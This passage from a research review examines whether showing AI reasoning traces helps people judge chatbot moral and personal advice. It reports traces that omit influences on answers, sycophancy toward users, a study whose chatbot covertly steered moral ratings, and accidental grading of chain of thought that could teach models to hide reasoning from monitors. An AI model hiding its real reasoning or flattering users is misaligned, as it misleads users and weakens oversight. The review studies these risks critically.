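Someone who read only the answer would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The most extreme example was OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces contained the relevant words in 93% of cases but whose answers never did. Models were more open about the professor's opinion, mentioning it in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases.

The search was crude and may have overstated the gap between trace and answer. Its keywords included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which often appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint, and a trace of several thousand words is more likely to contain them than a short answer is. Still, the results give some support to showing people the raw trace, since a justification attached to the answer is less likely to reveal an awkward influence. A summary could fall anywhere between the two, depending on what the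 summariser keeps.

Researchers can run a hint test on moral advice without knowing which answer is right. They could submit the same account of a quarrel twice, once ending with "I think she owes me an apology" and once without that sentence. If the verdict changes, the trace should mention the sentence. The test would catch verdicts that shift toward the user's opinion but are presented as impartial.

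### The moral content of traces

Work on moral dilemmas has mostly looked at the kinds of reasons models give. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They sorted the models' reasons into 16 types. Half were consequentialist (based on outcomes, such as saving more lives) and half were deontological (based on duties, such as treating everyone equally). Their main measure is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones.

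When models reasoned before deciding, the average was 0.05, close to an even split between consequentialist and deontological reasons. When they decided first and explained afterwards, it was 0.23, or about 62% consequentialist to 38% deontological. These averages show that reasoning beforehand favoured outcomes less than explaining afterwards did. They don't show that it favoured duties, which is how Samway and colleagues describe it.

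The decisions moved the other way, with models that reasoned first choosing the larger group more often than models that decided first (0.79 versus 0.64, where 1 means always saving the larger group). This can happen because a model may save five people over one on the grounds that every life is equally valuable, which this scheme counts as a deontological reason. The reasons given beforehand also predicted the decisions better than the explanations given afterwards did. That fits the idea that the explanations are partly for show, but it is a correlation across models, and Samway and colleagues don't claim that the reasons caused the decisions.

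In five of six pairs, a purpose-built reasoning model gave more consequentialist reasons than an ordinary counterpart told to think step by step. The average shift was about 0.16, but with only six pairs the evidence is thin (p = 0.04). Consequentialists count everyone's welfare, so this isn't evidence of a shift towards selfishness. In a public goods game, a consequentialist would contribute, because giving up 50 points produces 150 for other people. But an argument about outcomes can easily become selfish if it leaves out someone's welfare.

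*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) rated how advanced models' moral reasons sound on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. AI judges placed 86% of more than 600 responses from 13 models in the top two stages, compared with only about 20% of people's reasoning. The dilemma made little difference, with the average stage being 5.61 for a trolley problem and 5.28 for a case of stolen food. Telling the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher had no significant effect.

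Kasat and colleagues conclude that models have learnt to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning about the problem in front of them. The second part of that conclusion is too strong, because two responses can both appeal to human dignity and still weigh quite different facts, and a six-point scale that puts nearly every response at the top can't measure that difference. Still, if a model talks about dignity and fairness whatever the question, readers can't use that language to judge whether a particular piece of advice is good.

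They also report that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices typical of lower stages. The mismatch was smallest in large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. This finding is harder to interpret because Kohlberg scored people's reasons, and in his scheme the same action can follow from reasoning at almost any stage. Someone might return a lost wallet out of fear of the police or out of respect for its owner. A better test would check whether the stated principle supports the recommended action. A model would fail, for example, if it praised honesty in its trace and then recommended hiding a debt from a spouse.

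### Training traces to please

Showing traces to users could make the traces less faithful. Developers often train models on people's ratings of replies. If raters can see the trace, they will tend to give higher ratings when it is warm and even-handed than when the model writes in it that the user sounds defensive. Training on those ratings makes warm traces more common, whether or not the considerations behind the answer have changed. After enough of this training, the trace becomes another way to persuade readers, and they can no longer use it to find something the answer leaves out.

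Developers discuss a related risk in reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs a grader scores highly. OpenAI uses traces to detect misbehaviour, and its policy is to avoid grading them during RL, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide the rest of its reasoning. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT stands for chain of thought), OpenAI disclosed that it had graded some traces by accident. It found no clear sign that the affected models' traces had become less useful for monitoring, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure from such grading would make traces less informative.

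In an outside assessment published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about deploying the models. Redwood was harsher about Anthropic. According to Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward calculation in training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

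These accidents show that keeping traces out of the reward takes deliberate effort, even at companies that intend to do it. They involved automated grading, not users' reactions, so they don't show that displaying traces has made any of them more flattering. Thumbs-up ratings on replies with visible traces could also put training pressure on the traces, unless the developer keeps those ratings out of training or collects them from people who can't see the trace.

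Leaving the trace alone also has drawbacks. Rewards that depend only on the final answer do not directly encourage readable reasoning. Young notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained this way, mixed languages in its traces and was hard to follow. Few people seeking advice about a family problem would want to read such traces. If a company shows a summary written by a separate model, as Anthropic does, it can make the displayed text pleasant without training the reasoning to be pleasant. But the summary, which is the only version most users see, is then under pressure to please.

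### What an unfaithful trace is worth

Suppose a user worries that the chatbot sided with them only because they made clear what they wanted to hear. They read the trace and find no mention of it. How much this should reassure them depends on how often traces admit such an influence. Say there is a 30% chance that the user's wishes changed the verdict, that the trace would admit it 54% of the time, as with the professor's opinion in Young's test, and that traces never admit to an influence that wasn't there. Then

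chance of influence after a silent trace = (0.30 × 0.46) / (0.30 × 0.46 + 0.70) ≈ 16%

When the trace doesn't mention the influence, the chance that it affected the advice falls by roughly half. If traces mentioned the influence only 25% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall rate in 2025, the chance would fall only from 30% to 24%. Both estimates of how often traces mention an influence come from exam questions, so the rate for advice about a quarrel could be higher or lower.

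The argument in the trace can still be sound, and the user can check its facts. For example, their brother's messages should show whether he agreed to split the vet's bill and then refused, as stated in the trace. But the user can't safely assume that the model searched as thoroughly for reasons on the other side. If it started from the answer the user wanted, it might never have considered the brother's offer to pay in instalments. Resubmitting the story from the brother's point of view would probably reveal more about such omissions than rereading the trace.

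## Records of real use and surveys

Usage records show what people choose to discuss with chatbots, whereas experiments mostly give them moral questions the researchers chose. But most of the large sets of records come from the companies that run the chatbots.

### How often people ask

In a 2025 study of ChatGPT, OpenAI found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. A United Nations University article cites this figure to dispel the "myth" that AI is becoming people's therapist, but it also reports that ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion messages a day, and 1.9% of that is nearly 48 million messages a day.

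Some personal advice may also be hard to identify in OpenAI's categories. A request for help wording a refusal to a cousin could count as writing, and a question about whether to lend the cousin money could count as practical guidance. Practical guidance was still among the leading uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which reported more than 1 billion users. Outside work, the largest share of messages fell under "asking". OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information or clarification, so the category covers both questions about train times and requests for an opinion on a marriage.

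Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier then found the ones in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. These made up about 6% of conversations and were most often about health (27%) or careers (26%). Relationships accounted for 12% of them, or about 0.7% of all conversations. Ethics had its own category but wasn't among the four largest. People may rarely label a problem as moral, and a question about whether to forgive a friend would probably be counted under relationships.

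Surveys count people rather than messages. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five did, compared with 54% who used chatbots to search for information (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Pew also found that 12% of US teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice (reported in Silberling, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 2026).

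These figures are compatible with the small shares in the company data. Someone who asks for recipes every day and about their marriage twice a year counts fully in Pew's figure and hardly at all in OpenAI's. But emotional support isn't the same as moral advice. People can vent about their boss without asking what to do, or ask how to divide an inheritance without wanting comfort.

### How often people question the answer

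Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what people type after a chatbot answers. They used two public collections: ShareChat, which contains conversations that users chose to share, and WildChat, whose users agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations recorded. A language model labelled 489,283 replies. In about three-quarters of cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Biswas and Lin sorted those replies into three kinds:

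- checking, such as "Are you sure?" or a request for a source;
- challenging, which means disputing the answer or offering a correction;
- accepting, which means carrying on without doing either.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies. The other 71.3% includes replies from users who looked the answer up elsewhere or privately disagreed but moved on, so it doesn't measure the rate of deference. The count also excludes users who read the answer and never replied.

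Answers with a reasoning trace in the record drew more challenges. After adjusting for topic, model, answer length and a few other features, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.28 times as high with a trace (95% interval 1.24 to 1.33). So if answers without a trace drew 20 challenges for every 100 acceptances, similar answers with one would draw about 26. The estimate for checking was similar, at 1.21, but its interval ran from 0.90 to 1.63.

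We would expect that pattern if visible reasoning gave people something to object to, but there are more ordinary explanations. Models tend to reason at length about hard questions, where they are also more likely to be wrong, and people who choose a thinking mode may already be more demanding. The results also differed between collections. Traces were more closely associated with challenging than with checking in ShareChat, but more closely with checking in WildChat. The records show that the exported file contained the trace, but not whether the trace was on the user's screen.

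Other features of the answer didn't predict much either. Biswas and Lin tried to predict whether users would accept, check or challenge an answer, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the answer's features scored 0.551, while those based on the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant replies, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged more than 70% of the time. Such conversations were more common in technical help than in writing, which makes sense, since users can run code and see it fail.

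Pushback on a chatbot's personal advice may not be a sign of careful thought. Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Relationship conversations had more pushback and more sycophancy, but a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures suggests that this accounts for only about one point of the nine-point gap. Anthropic's explanation is that staying neutral under pressure is harder for Claude when it has only one side of the story.

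A user who replies "no, you don't understand what she's like" would count as scrutinising the answer, and the model may respond by siding with the user against her. Overall, 25% of relationship conversations showed sycophancy. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems that included this kind of pushback, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test built from real conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic said it couldn't attribute the improvement to that training because much else had changed between the models.

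### Handing over judgement

The largest study of people giving up their own judgement to a chatbot also comes mainly from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

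Two of the study's categories are close to moral deference. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users delegate moral judgements to the AI. It is mild if users occasionally ask for Claude's opinion on values, moderate if they regularly ask things like "tell me if I'm a good person", and severe if they systematically hand over moral judgement, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance". Action distortion potential arises when users delegate decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to an ex-partner. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

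| Potential for distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare and much more extreme than ordinary deference. Someone who asks once whether they were unfair to their brother and accepts the answer would be a mild case at most. The three levels for value judgements add up to about 2% of all conversations, but much of Claude's traffic is programming and other work where the issue hardly arises. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

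The boundaries between levels are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but with only four levels, counting "none", that allows a lot of disagreement. For example, a rater who called every severe case moderate would still be within one level on all of those cases.

In the typical value-judgement case, a user asked for a verdict and Claude gave one. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and users rarely objected. In the action cases, Claude often wrote complete messages, which users seemed to send unchanged. Anthropic stresses that users sought this out, and that Claude mostly did what they asked rather than steering them.

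Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had followed, and found them for actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of around 50 cases, people had messaged family members, ex-partners and people they were dating, using text that Claude had drafted or coached them through. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements, but they could detect them only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. This method would miss people who had accepted Claude's moral verdict as their own and had not yet changed their minds.

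User ratings give a similarly partial view. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When there were signs that a user had actually acted against their values, the share fell below average. Anthropic interprets this as a difference between how such conversations feel at the time and afterwards. That is plausible, but the second result is partly built into the method, because regret was one of the signs and someone who was happy to have sent the message would not have counted.

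Sharma and colleagues rated seven things, but not whether the user could see Claude's thinking, so their findings can't be linked to displayed reasoning. They also measured harm by the user's own values. They say that deferring isn't a problem in itself, but becomes one when it leads people away from the truth or from what they care about. Suppose a man cares more about money than about his cousin, and Claude helps him justify keeping a deposit they had both paid. He has acted in line with his values, so by this definition he isn't disempowered, and the cousin's loss isn't counted. The study is therefore a poor guide to advice that favors the user at someone else's expense.

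### Reluctance that weakens on contact

People are wary of AI advice when asked about it in general terms. In a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought the opposite, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026).

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested whether this reluctance persists after people read the advice. They gave 642 people dilemmas from The Ethicist, the New York Times column, and compared the columnist's replies with GPT-4's. One group saw no advice and chose to hear from an AI rather than a human expert for 27.4% of dilemmas. A second group read both replies, labeled by source, and preferred the AI's for 46.8%. A third group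 read the same replies without labels and preferred the AI's for 53.7%.

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may reflect people warming to the AI after seeing its work, but some of it could come from a change in the question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The first group chose an adviser, while the second chose the more useful of two texts. The cleaner comparison, between the second and third groups, shows that labelling the advice as AI-generated made people about 7 percentage points less likely to choose it.

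They suggest that people may trust language models more than other algorithms because the advice comes with reasoning, which makes the AI's thinking seem transparent. Their experiment didn't test this, since every reply included reasons. However, for four of the twenty dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its advice. In those cases, the columnist had given clear instructions while GPT-4 had been more abstract. If that was the cause, those readers wanted a verdict more than further deliberation.

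Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that the columnist, philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to the "cultural average" it had found in its training. Either could make advice popular whether or not it is right.

Like Landes and colleagues, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found a gap between trust and influence. Its 6,896 participants in 12 countries trusted human advisers more than the AI, but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice. So a survey in which most people say they wouldn't take moral advice from a chatbot is weak evidence about whether reading such advice would influence them.

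### What a log leaves out

Usage data could show whether people who open the thinking panel follow the advice more often. But Biswas and Lin's records don't include clicks, and the usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic cover topics and types of request but not how often users expand the panel. Even a complete record of clicks would be hard to interpret, because people who choose to open the panel may differ from those who don't.

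Suppose that 100 users are inclined to doubt a chatbot and 100 are inclined to trust it. The doubters follow its advice 40% of the time and the trusting users 80%, and reading the reasoning makes no difference to either. If 30 of the doubters open the panel but only 10 of the trusting users do, then

followed, among those who opened it = (30 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.8) / 40 = 50%

followed, among those who didn't = (70 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.8) / 160 = 62.5%

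The log would show a gap of 12.5 points, as if seeing the reasoning made people defer less, even though it had no effect. If enthusiasts were more likely to open the panel, reasoning would look persuasive instead. Adjusting for the topic or length of the conversation wouldn't fix this, because the log doesn't record users' doubts. A company could avoid the problem by opening the panel automatically for a random half of users.

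Such a study would still need to find out what those users did next. Someone who writes "Perfect, I'll send this" may never send it, and someone who stops replying may have followed the advice exactly. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals, any of which could have decided what they did. Anthropic said it could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom they would have asked instead, and proposed interviewing people afterwards. After a quarrel, those interviews would cover only the user's side unless researchers also spoke to the other person, such as a sister who received the message.

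## Ways of presenting reasoning that have been tested

Experiments, unlike studies of usage logs, can assign displays at random. Researchers have varied the timing of displays and tested confidence labels, sources, pauses, counterarguments and warnings. Nearly all of these experiments used factual questions, work tasks or consumer choices. Whether a result carries over to moral or interpersonal advice depends on why the display worked, since some displays work only when there is a correct answer to find.

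### When the reasoning appears

An interface can show reasoning along with the answer, after a delay, or only when the user presses a button. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Seeing the Reasoning* by giving 68 people six simple factual questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. People accepted the AI's answer 89% of the time when the reasoning appeared at once, 95% when it appeared after a delay, and 88% when it was behind a button. The differences were not statistically significant.

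The experiment was too small to show that timing doesn't matter. With about 23 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between instant and on-demand reasoning runs roughly 10 points either way. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, showing reasoning raised agreement by about 4 points when participants had private information. A timing effect twice that large could have gone undetected here. Acceptance was also close to 90% in every group, so no display could have raised it much.

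Waiting by itself seems to do little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) showed people the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before giving them the AI's recommendation on a science question. They did this only when someone had just reported low trust in the AI, hoping the person would take good advice more seriously. Decisions did not improve. Some of Cox's participants said a pause reassured them, but they were rating a chatbot that had just responded to their own feelings.

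For personal advice, putting the reasoning behind a button mainly changes who reads it. Someone who wants permission to skip a funeral may accept the answer without opening the reasoning, while someone with doubts may open it. Some of Sun's participants asked for a summary first, with the full reasoning available on request. The results give no strong reason to think this layout makes people defer more or less. Length may not matter much either, since in the hiring experiment one paragraph of reasoning had about the same effect as three.

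### How sure the reasoning sounds

Sun and colleagues found a clearer effect from a single sentence at the end of the reasoning. People accepted the answer 96% of the time when that sentence expressed confidence, 84% when it expressed doubt, and 91% when there was no such sentence. Every participant saw each kind of sentence with both sound and flawed reasoning, so the sentence was no guide to the quality of the reasoning. The 12-point gap between confidence and doubt therefore mostly reflects unwarranted deference.

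Flawed reasoning lowered acceptance by 8 points, from 94% to 86%. The tone of one sentence therefore mattered at least as much as a mistake such as placing Miami in California. In that example, readers who rejected the AI's answer because of the mistake rejected a true statement.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested confidence labels on a much larger scale. They showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The screenshot had either no indicator or one of the following: a high or low confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or icons with confident or hesitant wording. People rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence 3.77 out of 5 and those labelled low confidence 3.62. The same participants rated correct answers 3.77 and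 incorrect ones 3.62. The labels, which the researchers assigned at random, therefore affected accuracy ratings as much as whether the answer was correct.

These effects are small, and the type of indicator made no detectable difference to trust once people learned whether the answer was right. That is reassuring for advice whose results people can see, such as how often to water a snake plant, because the plant's condition will eventually show if the advice was bad. But nobody reveals the correct answer to a quarrel, so a confident label's small initial effect on trust could last.

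People also disagree about what an AI's confidence percentage means. In eight interviews before the experiment, Warren and colleagues found that some people took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". The percentage would be even harder to interpret in moral advice. "85% sure that you owe her an apology" could mean that most people would agree, or that the verdict holds if the user's story is true.

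In Warren's survey of 1,000 American users, 58% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident in its relationship and family advice, compared with 79% for health advice. Such a warning would be more useful if it specified what the chatbot was unsure about. For example, a chatbot could be sure that breaking a promise calls for an apology but unsure whether the user had made one.

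### Sources, contradictions and check buttons

Sources let readers check an answer against something other than the AI's own argument. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, tested sources with 308 people using hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs. An invented AI called Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

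| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Two of the differences are negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's errors were more believable than its correct answers. Explanations raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points, though the second increase is less certain because its standard error is roughly 3 points. Sources were the only addition that clearly raised agreement with correct answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones.

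Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source in any of their four chances. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who click are probably more careful to begin with, so reading the sources probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when it didn't). In one case, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Only three explanations contained contradictions, each for a different question, so the difference could partly reflect the questions. But Park, Deng and colleagues found a similar effect in their moral-scenario experiment, where they planted contradictions at random.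 Kim and colleagues suggest software that highlights contradictions.

Explanations also made people less likely to ask more questions. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% of participants wrote a follow-up question if there was no explanation, and 28% did if there was one. On a factual question, this may simply mean that they were satisfied. But someone asking about a quarrel with their sister might mention only in a follow-up that she had just lost her job, so a satisfying explanation could end the conversation before the user shares the most important fact.

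A more explicit check is a button that verifies a chatbot's answer against evidence. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that Liao and Sundar tested one on 477 people using a health chatbot that gave false information, including a claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy. Some users had to press the button, some could choose to, and others saw only a small warning icon. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, including nearly half of those who had the choice.

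Lower trust doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that broke an AI's answers into separate claims and matched each one to evidence in scientific papers. The researchers trusted the AI less than with ordinary citations, but they didn't edit its text noticeably more. They were short of time and found the extra information cluttered. With 26 people, a modest change in editing could have gone undetected.

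These tools should carry over to the factual parts of moral advice. A chatbot could link to a survey to support its claim about how often loans between siblings go unpaid, or quote the message in which the brother agreed to pay. But a source can't settle how much a late repayment should count against ten years of kindness. A link beside one factual claim could even lead readers to think the whole verdict has been checked.

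### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing began in medicine and aviation, with tools such as checklists and a "diagnostic time-out" before a doctor commits to a diagnosis. Its best-known test with AI advice is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) discuss in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Forcing steps reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

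Newer experiments suggest that it matters what people are asked to do before they judge an AI's output. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task along with the draft it produced. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to answer a "what if" question about how the result would change if a step were different, and some did both. The assumptions question reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so a designer relying on their ratings would have chosen the less effective question.

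That result is encouraging for personal advice, whose main weakness is often an assumption about someone the chatbot has never heard from. A user who has to finish the sentence "This advice assumes that my sister..." might notice that nobody has asked the sister why she left early. Asking users only for their own verdict first would probably help less, because people in the middle of a quarrel usually have one already.

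A plain pause also reduced over-reliance in a study by Srinivasan and Thomason. Only people who had just rated their trust at nine or ten out of ten had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation before they could give a final answer. They had already answered the question themselves, so the pause gave them time to compare their answer with the AI's. It might do less for someone who has only the chatbot's answer.

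Three kinds of cognitive forcing also failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric risk decisions in an experiment with 373 people (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026, *AI Watchdog*). The failure was most marked among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

Their own experiment tested warnings against a chatbot that flattered users, favoured certain brands or slipped in things they hadn't asked for. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation. For some of them, an animated dog in the browser gave an alert when it detected a manipulative reply. Participants without any help followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, and those who got the dog's warnings followed 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other figures.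 The experiment therefore doesn't show that writing a response made the warnings less effective, but there is no sign that it helped. Briefing people on the tricks beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance.

The flattery result is the most relevant to quarrels. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering replies as manipulative, and they followed the recommendations in 77% of them, more than for any other trick. A tool that acts only when users notice flattery would rarely act. One that warns users when the flattery appears is more likely to help, though the participants were planning trips, and people have much more reason to want flattery to be true when they are fighting with a parent.

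### Arguments against the advice

A display can include reasons to reject the AI's recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason called these counter-explanations and had GPT-4o write them for science questions and for diagnoses by practising doctors. In a typical one, GPT-4o wrote that bronchitis was the most likely diagnosis but that certain symptoms could point to something else. When people's trust was at nine or ten, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%, and final decisions became more accurate.

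Showing counter-explanations every time worked less well. In the setting where the AI was overconfident, highly trusting users who always saw them did worse than those who never saw them. The researchers suspect that people stop reading them closely. But showing them selectively requires knowing how much the user trusts the AI. Participants rated their trust after every question, once they had learned whether the AI was right, and attempts to estimate trust from their behaviour weren't accurate enough. A chatbot that gives family advice wouldn't have these ratings, and its users wouldn't be told whether its advice was right.

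The engineering-exam experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion, since people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against. This format should suit moral questions, because good opposing arguments are usually easier to find for them than for physics problems. However, readers might take a counterargument as a sign that the AI considers their answer wrong. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes a sensible precaution against this. Participants judged two trolley dilemmas, then saw ChatGPT's arguments against their decisions from five perspectives. The researchers told them that ChatGPT had prepared arguments against both answers and had not found theirs incorrect.

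Two-sided reasoning can give people an excuse for what they already want to do. If a user selling a flat asks whether to tell a buyer about damp, a balanced display has to include an argument for keeping quiet, which a reluctant seller can use as a reason not to tell. Experiments with factual questions can't reveal this problem, because their participants gain nothing from believing the wrong answer. Explaining which argument is stronger and why could reduce the problem, but the display would then include a verdict again.

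### Questions in place of verdicts

A chatbot can also ask questions instead of giving its verdict. For example, it might ask a user whether they would have accepted the same excuse from their brother, rather than tell them that they were unfair. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were better at telling good claims from bad ones when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained the assessment or gave no feedback.

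Asking questions appeals for moral advice because the user has to do some of the reasoning, which is closer to what Hills means by understanding. But questions can steer people too, just as verdicts can. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". Its hidden task was to change how immoral people rated an action on a scale from 1 to 9, and the changes lasted. If someone's rating was below 5, the chatbot was supposed to raise it by using questions and comparisons to draw attention to foreseeable harm or neglected duties.

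A question such as "Have you thought about how this will affect your children?" gives one consideration more weight than the rest without making a claim. This makes it harder to dispute than a verdict, because the user has no stated position to disagree with. A fair set of questions would have to cover both sides, and someone would still have to choose them.

### The person who isn't there

When an AI gives advice about a quarrel, the obvious thing to add is the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery may have made people less willing to repair a conflict because the flattering replies said less about the other person's perspective. But their evidence for this is an exploratory comparison of the replies. The critical replies also told people they were in the wrong, which could have made them less certain even without any mention of the other person.

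A proper test of the idea would keep the verdict the same and add or remove a paragraph about the other person. Nobody seems to have run one yet. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes fairly close. It compared chatbots that had the same instructions on tone and format. One agreed with the user, and another presented several perspectives without taking a side. Two of the studies also included a third that challenged the user. The neutral chatbot's responses resemble advice that includes a paragraph about the other person, but they differ from the agreeable chatbot's in their verdict as well as in the perspectives they offer.

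A paragraph about the absent person may help somewhat. In the hiring experiment, displayed reasoning led people to give slightly too little weight to what the AI didn't know, and such a paragraph would draw attention to that gap. But the chatbot has to guess the absent person's side from the account of someone who is angry with them. If it guesses that the user's sister left dinner early because she was tired, the user may feel they have considered her side when she actually left because of something the user said. Suggesting that the user ask her avoids that mistake, but someone avoiding a hard conversation will find that advice the easiest to ignore.

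### Saying whose interest the advice serves

A line such as "this option saves you money at your brother's expense" would tell users directly that the advice favors them over someone else. No study seems to have tested such a line. The closest evidence is on disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest, which has had mixed results.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports a classic experiment in which disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest hurt the people they advised. Some people estimated the value of a jar of coins and were paid more for accuracy. Advisers with a better view of the jar suggested a figure, and some of them were paid more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The estimators therefore earned less than when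 the conflict wasn't disclosed.

Invented figures show how that can happen. Suppose a jar holds $10. Without disclosure, the adviser says $14 and the estimator subtracts $1 out of caution, which leaves an error of $3. With disclosure, the adviser says $17 and the estimator subtracts three times as much, $3, but the error grows to $4.

In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers inflate their advice because they expect the recipient to discount it, and disclosure makes them feel entitled to be biased because the recipient has been warned. Later work supports the finding about advisers more strongly than the finding about recipients. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) applied the design to house prices. When Sah repeated that experiment in 2019, disclosure again made the advice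 more biased, but she found little or no effect on recipients.

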